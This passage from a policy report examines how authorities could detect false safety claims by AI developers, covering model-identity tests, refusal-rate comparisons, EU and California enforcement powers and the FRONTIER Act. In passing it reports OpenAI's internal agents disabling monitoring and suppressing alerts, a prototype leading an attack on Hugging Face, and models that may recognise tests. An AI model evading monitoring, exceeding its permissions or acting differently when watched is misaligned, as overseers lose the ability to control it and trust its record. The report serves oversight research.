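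A developer could also send data to an authority regularly. Since 2022, the Commission has collected readings from fuel meters in new cars, according to Fuels & Lubes' *Europe falling short on curbing car emissions, auditors warn*. The Joint Research Centre uses real-world data to help identify the vehicles whose official carbon dioxide figures are most likely to be wrong. An AI developer could report its refusal rates and every version it served. It would control this evidence and could falsify it, but an authority could compare the reports with test purchases and customers' logs, which might expose a false claim about a safeguard or an undisclosed change of model.

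### Is it the model that evaluators assessed?

A company could pass an assessment with one model and then answer some of its customers' requests with a cheaper one. No single answer would reveal this, but a statistical test on a few hundred answers might. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes such a test.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore work out how surprising an answer would be if that model had written it. The difficulty is that honest companies run the same model with different settings. One of these is "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. API-TAIL handles this in three steps:

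1. It scores how surprising each answer is, compared with what the model would typically write at a given temperature.
2. It finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average out as close to zero as possible.
3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above what it expects, and compares the count with those from honest settings.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often the test detected that another model had written 10% of the answers. The advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the testers used each service's default settings.

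| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| A smaller model from the Qwen family | 99% |
| The previous Qwen release, run by an outside provider | 69% |
| The same previous release, run by its developer | 0% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. But the last row shows that a clean result doesn't prove the model is the right one. An older method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts any observable deviation as a difference, including one caused by compressing the model. When TokenRhythm adjusted that method to tolerate honest variation, the adjusted version detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison, because TokenRhythm was testing its own adaptation of a competing method.

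Both methods require the weights of the advertised model, so they suit models such as Qwen, which many companies can download and host. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outside researchers can't use these methods to check those models. The European Commission could use them, because it has the power to demand the weights.

Even the right weights don't guarantee the right behaviour. *The name is not the model* describes a case in which a safe outcome depended on the system that routed requests behind a model's name. An identity test could have confirmed the weights and missed the problem. The case involved one router and 100 trials, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

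### When the refusal rate falls

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 490 of 500 forbidden requests before release, or 98%. Three months later, an authority sends 400 requests of its own from ordinary accounts, and the model refuses 368, or 92%. If the requests are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. There are several innocent ones:

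- The authority's requests were harder or covered different subjects.
- The two teams disagreed about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.
- The developer tested the model together with a filter that customers using it through other software don't get.
- The developer has since updated the model, perhaps because it refused too many harmless requests.
- Users now have web search or another tool that changes the answers.
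- The model recognised the first test.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes such as model updates or new tools. An authority can narrow the explanation further by sending each set of requests from both kinds of account and having one team score all the answers. The table shows the refusal rates the authority might find.

| Developer's requests, evaluator's account | Developer's requests, ordinary account | Authority's requests, evaluator's account | Authority's requests, ordinary account | What probably matters |
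|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 92% | The requests |
| 98% | 92% | 98% | 92% | The account |
| 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | Something that changed after the first test, or an error in it |

The difference in the first row may arise because the authority's requests are harder or because the model detects that the developer's requests are a test. To tell which, the authority could rewrite the developer's requests in the style of real users and see whether the refusal rate falls.

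The second row looks most like Volkswagen's cheating, because the evaluator gets a better-behaved product than the customer. It could still have an innocent cause, such as an extra filter the developer forgot to switch off after an evaluation. In the third row, the authority would want to test the version the developer originally assessed. If the developer has kept it and it still refuses 98%, the original report was probably accurate. If the old version refuses only 92%, the authority has good reason to ask for the original results and find out who saw them.

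### What the law requires after release

The AI Act requires the most monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Their providers will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the main high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

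Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had duties on systemic risk and serious incidents. These duties would be hard to meet without watching how people use the models. Providers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also commit to monitoring their models after release.

Unlike the car rules, the Act doesn't appear to set a minimum number of tests, so a busy AI Office could go a long time without testing anything. If the Office had to run a small quota of anonymous tests and publish the results, the public could at least see when it wasn't testing.

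California's SB 53 doesn't impose a general duty to monitor models after release, so a developer may never discover some of the incidents it would have to report. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law also neither requires the state to sample models nor gives it a stream of usage data.

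### What monitoring misses

Usage logs contain medical questions, company secrets and much else that people would not want an official to read. Some business customers also insist that the developer store none of their conversations. An authority could ask for totals instead, but it couldn't tell from them whether the developer had counted correctly. As a compromise, approved reviewers could read a small random sample with names removed. Test purchases largely avoid the privacy problem, since the testers write the requests themselves.

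A few hundred test purchases will almost certainly miss rare failures. The logs probably contain them, but someone still has to find them. Suppose that 100 of a service's ten million daily conversations involve a dangerous failure. A detector that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day along with 90 real ones. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations for each real failure. A developer that overlooked a danger among them would not necessarily be hiding it.

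The largest gap in monitoring after release is models that a company uses only internally. No customer can buy a sample of them, and they produce no public answers on which to run an identity test. Even a very good programme of test purchases would not have revealed the behaviour of the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Employees and embedded evaluators may see how an internal model behaves, but, like Transluce at OpenAI, they don't always have permission to tell the public.

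The law provides only a limited substitute. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can compare one summary with the next, but it doesn't receive the underlying logs. If a developer left three bad test runs out of its assessment of an internal model, the summary would probably leave them out too, and customers couldn't discover the problem because they don't use the model.

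## What must authorities be able to do with a lead?

Suppose an employee tells the state that a developer's summary of an internal model's risks leaves out three of the ten test runs. This is only an accusation until somebody obtains the test records and finds out why the runs are missing. An authority has to understand the tip, protect the person who sent it, secure the records, demand the rest of the evidence, have someone test the model, and punish a lie if it can prove one, and the investigation can fail at any of these steps.

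### Receiving and sorting reports

A good intake form has fields for the model and version, the allegedly false statement, and what the person saw firsthand. Even a complete report may reach an office that can't do much with it alone. In California, employees' tips usually go to the attorney general, while developers send incident reports and quarterly summaries about internal models to the Office of Emergency Services. An official who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it, so the two offices need to compare what they receive. In the European Union, the AI Office receives both whistleblowers' reports and incident reports.

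California's intake also started slowly. After SB 53 took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system. In the meantime, developers had to use contact details on the office's website.

Protecting the source gets harder once the authority starts asking questions. If the authority asks for "runs 3, 6 and 9" in its first letter, the company will know that the source has seen the results file, which perhaps four people can open. Asking for every test of every model that year would protect the source better, but the request would take longer to answer and give the company's lawyers more to object to.

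Most authorities will have to decide which reports to investigate. As an invented example, suppose an office receives 200 reports in a year and 20 are true. Its screening passes 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Passed on for investigation | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Rejected | 4 | 162 | 166 |

The screeners reject 90% of the false reports, but there were nine times as many false reports as true ones, so fewer than half of the 34 that go forward are true. A second, independent screening with the same accuracy would leave about 15 reports, 13 of them true, but it would also reject about three more true ones. The office should therefore keep rejected reports on file in case someone else later reports the same system card.

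The screeners need enough technical knowledge to recognise, for example, that a broken server could explain three missing runs, and to know which log would show whether it did. Ganz and Koch wrote that the Californian government had barely any such expertise, and warned that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe instead.

### Securing and demanding the records

A company that learns of an investigation could delete evidence, so the authority should order it to preserve its records before explaining what it suspects. SB 53's duty to keep unredacted documents doesn't clearly cover the underlying test runs.

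AI developers' logs may also be incomplete because a model disabled the monitoring. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint against OpenAI says the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A gap might therefore mean that an employee deleted something, a model switched off the monitoring, or nobody had turned it on. Bills from the company that rented out the computers could at least show whether the model was running at the time.

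The authority then has to compel the company to hand over its records, and the company may answer slowly or incompletely. The Los Angeles Times reported that when California sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general's office said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, and the state has a reason to portray the company it is suing as uncooperative. Now that the state has sued, a court can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

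The records could prove that the three runs took place, but independent testers would need to repeat them on the same version of the model to show that they were sound. If the testers got the same dangerous answers, the authority would still have to show that the people who wrote the summary knew about the runs or, depending on the law, were at least careless. Without this proof, a case can fail even if everyone agrees that the published statement was false.

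### Who can do what?

The table compares California's two offices with the EU AI Office, which acts for the European Commission.

| | California's attorney general | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | Subpoenas | No such power in SB 53 | Formal requests for information and documents |
| Testing a model | No special access under SB 53 | No special access under SB 53 | Evaluations, with access to the weights if needed |
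| Alerts from an expert panel | None | None | Yes, from the scientific panel |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a court | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Other remedies | Court orders | None in SB 53 | Corrective measures; in serious cases, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
| Specialist staff | Building an AI programme | At least one AI policy researcher | Three people receive whistleblowers' reports |

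Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the most strictly regulated class. The Commission can then request information or evaluate the model. This lets researchers outside government prompt an official inquiry, although the Commission may decide not to act. No such alert appears to have become public.

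A large company can face much larger fines in the EU than in California. The EU's 3% limit exceeds €15 million once annual turnover passes €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred violations of SB 53 to impose a similar fine. The EU can also fine a company for ignoring a request or refusing access to its model, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

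On paper, then, the AI Office is much better equipped to turn a lead into proof. However, its preference for informal compliance dialogues could give a dishonest company time to prepare. The AI Act also doesn't appear to let officials search a developer's offices for evidence about a general-purpose model, so they can't carry out the kind of inspection that uncovered PIP's discarded containers.

There is little public information about staffing. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based on a Reuters interview, says that Attorney General Rob Bonta is building a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, but it gives no staff numbers. The authorities also compete with the companies for a small group of experts. One person who worked on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others has since joined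 the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic and a third is at OpenAI.

California may soon have more outside help with testing. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that two proposals from 2025 are now law, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement them quickly.

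On 18 November, Newsom also published recommendations for new laws that would require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations came from an executive order in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of the ideas were in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

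### What have the authorities done so far?

California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI has gone furthest in public. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, then served a subpoena at the end of September, about ten weeks after OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role. The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office also asked anyone with information to come forward. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

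Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called California's suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers many people. The state wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct.

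The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, each of the two named defendants would owe about $200,000. If it instead found that a hypothetical million users had each received a misleading statement, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion. The case could therefore cost OpenAI far more or far less than SB 53's penalties.

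The attack was already public, so the investigation is a poor test of whether the office could follow up a private tip about a missing test run. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 has been publicly reported. The Office of Emergency Services has not yet published its first summary of incidents. The AI Office has opened its investigation of OpenAI but does not appear to have fined any developer of general-purpose models. It has had the power to fine them for only four months, so the absence of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be.

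### Other ways to compel evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. Because the law covers deception in general, the FTC could pursue a false safety claim about risks too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order or an existing rule. The inquiry has not yet led to a public case.

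Congress can also issue subpoenas. A House committee used its investigative powers to collect the internal Boeing messages about the 737 MAX, but only after two planes had crashed. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and quotes Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas there will be. No committee appears to have subpoenaed an AI developer about safety claims yet, and some incoming committee leaders have opposed a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. A congressional committee can publish what it finds, but it can't fine a company for lying about its product.

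Private lawsuits are another possibility. SB 53 doesn't let the public sue over a false safety statement, as the National Law Review noted, so the four groups represented by Platkin LLP sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November under the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge lets the case proceed, the groups could demand internal documents. They will probably first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, as the law requires of private plaintiffs.

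The same complaint quotes a registration statement that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic misled investors in such a document, it would risk an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders. Outsiders can also compare what the company tells investors about its models with what it says in its system cards.

### When several channels miss the same deception

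Using several detection channels should catch more deception than relying on one. How much more depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four channels catch 10%, 20%, 15% and 15% of deceptions. If they fail independently, the share that at least one of them catches is

1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85) ≈ 48%

At the other extreme, the three weaker channels may catch nothing that the strongest one misses. The four together then catch only 20%, though the weaker three may help confirm what the strongest one finds.

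When the checks all depend on the developer's records, the result moves towards the lower figure. A developer might delete the three bad test runs from its main database. The auditor samples from that database, the incident report draws on it, and the official who asks for the usage logs gets a copy of it. All three checks will miss the deception because the runs are missing from their shared source, even if competent and entirely separate organisations carry them out.

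The effect can be large even if each channel's average detection rate stays the same. Suppose developers alter their records in half of all deceptions, and no channel catches any of those. To keep the same averages, the channels must catch 20%, 40%, 30% and 30% of the other half. Together they would catch about 76% of that half, or 38% of all deceptions instead of 48%. If developers altered their records in 80% of deceptions, the strongest channel would have to catch all the others to keep its 20% average, so the channels together would catch exactly 20%.

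An authority learns more from an additional channel if it draws on a different source of evidence, such as a test on an ordinary account, a contractor's own copy of the results, or the memory of the engineer who ran the test. A fifth body that reads the same database would add much less. Likewise, if the subpoenas from California, the FTC and Congress all produce the same edited files, the main benefit may be that the company has to give consistent answers to three sets of lawyers.

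### How the FRONTIER Act could displace state duties

A bill in Congress could change who receives much of this evidence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license independent verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

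Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, this clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said those laws would be "federalized". The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, so California could presumably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. The summary does not list SB 53's whistleblower protections among the displaced subjects, though employees might have fewer kinds of state-law violations to report.

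In some respects the federal duties would be stronger than the Californian ones:

- Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify.
- Large developers would undergo an annual audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.
- The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.
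- Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. This resembles the Gujarat reform, which paid auditors for accuracy. Unlike that reform, however, the Act would still let developers choose their verifiers.

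Supporters argue that one national standard is better than many state ones. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". A developer that has to report the same incident to three states, with different forms and deadlines, will spend time on paperwork that it could spend investigating. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted some changes.

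Opponents point out that states have acted while Congress has not. Much of their criticism concerns the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have displaced more state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but says losing state laws would make it harmful overall. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describing state lawmakers as a "backstop for tech accountability". ARI considered the July bill better but not yet good enough, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but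 Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

For detecting deception, the strongest objection is probably that the bill would make oversight depend more on one federal official. If the Under Secretary ignored a suspicious report, a state attorney general who had opted in could still act on it, but only to enforce the federal duties. California probably could not adopt Newsom's proposals for independent testing and wider incident reporting. If the state duties ended on the day the bill became law, there could also be months when neither set of rules fully applied, because developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits.

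Trahan has since moved towards the critics. According to Broadband Breakfast, she released a summary on 19 November of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that this version would also widen incident reporting and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The changes would let California keep stronger rules, but developers could again face several sets of duties. Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

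### What investigations cost

An authority that collects sensitive evidence becomes a target for thieves. Transcripts of a model hacking a company may contain working instructions for doing it again, and a copy of the weights would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government. Officials could reduce the risk by examining the weights on the developer's computers, but then the developer would control the equipment. To investigate most reports of missing results, officials wouldn't need the weights until they had read the test records.

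Investigations also hurt innocent companies and people. In the example above, 18 of the 34 reports that pass screening are false. If the authority named the company each time it opened an investigation, more than half the time it would damage a company's reputation over a false report. It could keep most investigations confidential until it had tested the main claim, and give the company a chance to explain. Earlier disclosure may be justified when other people need to protect themselves, as the owners of the Australian websites did.

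Suppose that screening a report takes one working day and investigating it takes 30. The 200 reports would take 1,220 days, which is more than five people's work for a year. Investigating them all without screening would take 6,000 days, or about 27 people's work for a year. These numbers are invented, and a case like the one against OpenAI could occupy a whole team for years. The workload may grow as companies disclose more. According to Reuters, OpenAI promised in September to favour transparency about incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

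The companies have to spend time too. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53 because it would make developers devote significant resources to "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is weaker after the incidents of 2026, but the burden is still heavier for small companies. A company with a hundred lawyers can easily answer a broad subpoena, while a developer with 30 employees might have to take its only safety engineers off their work for a month.

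Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would give smaller developers fewer duties, but it would define size by spending as well as revenue. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the Act would cover some well-funded companies that sell very little. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower these thresholds and the minimum computing power of 10^26 operations. A small company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power would therefore remain outside the law until Congress changed it.
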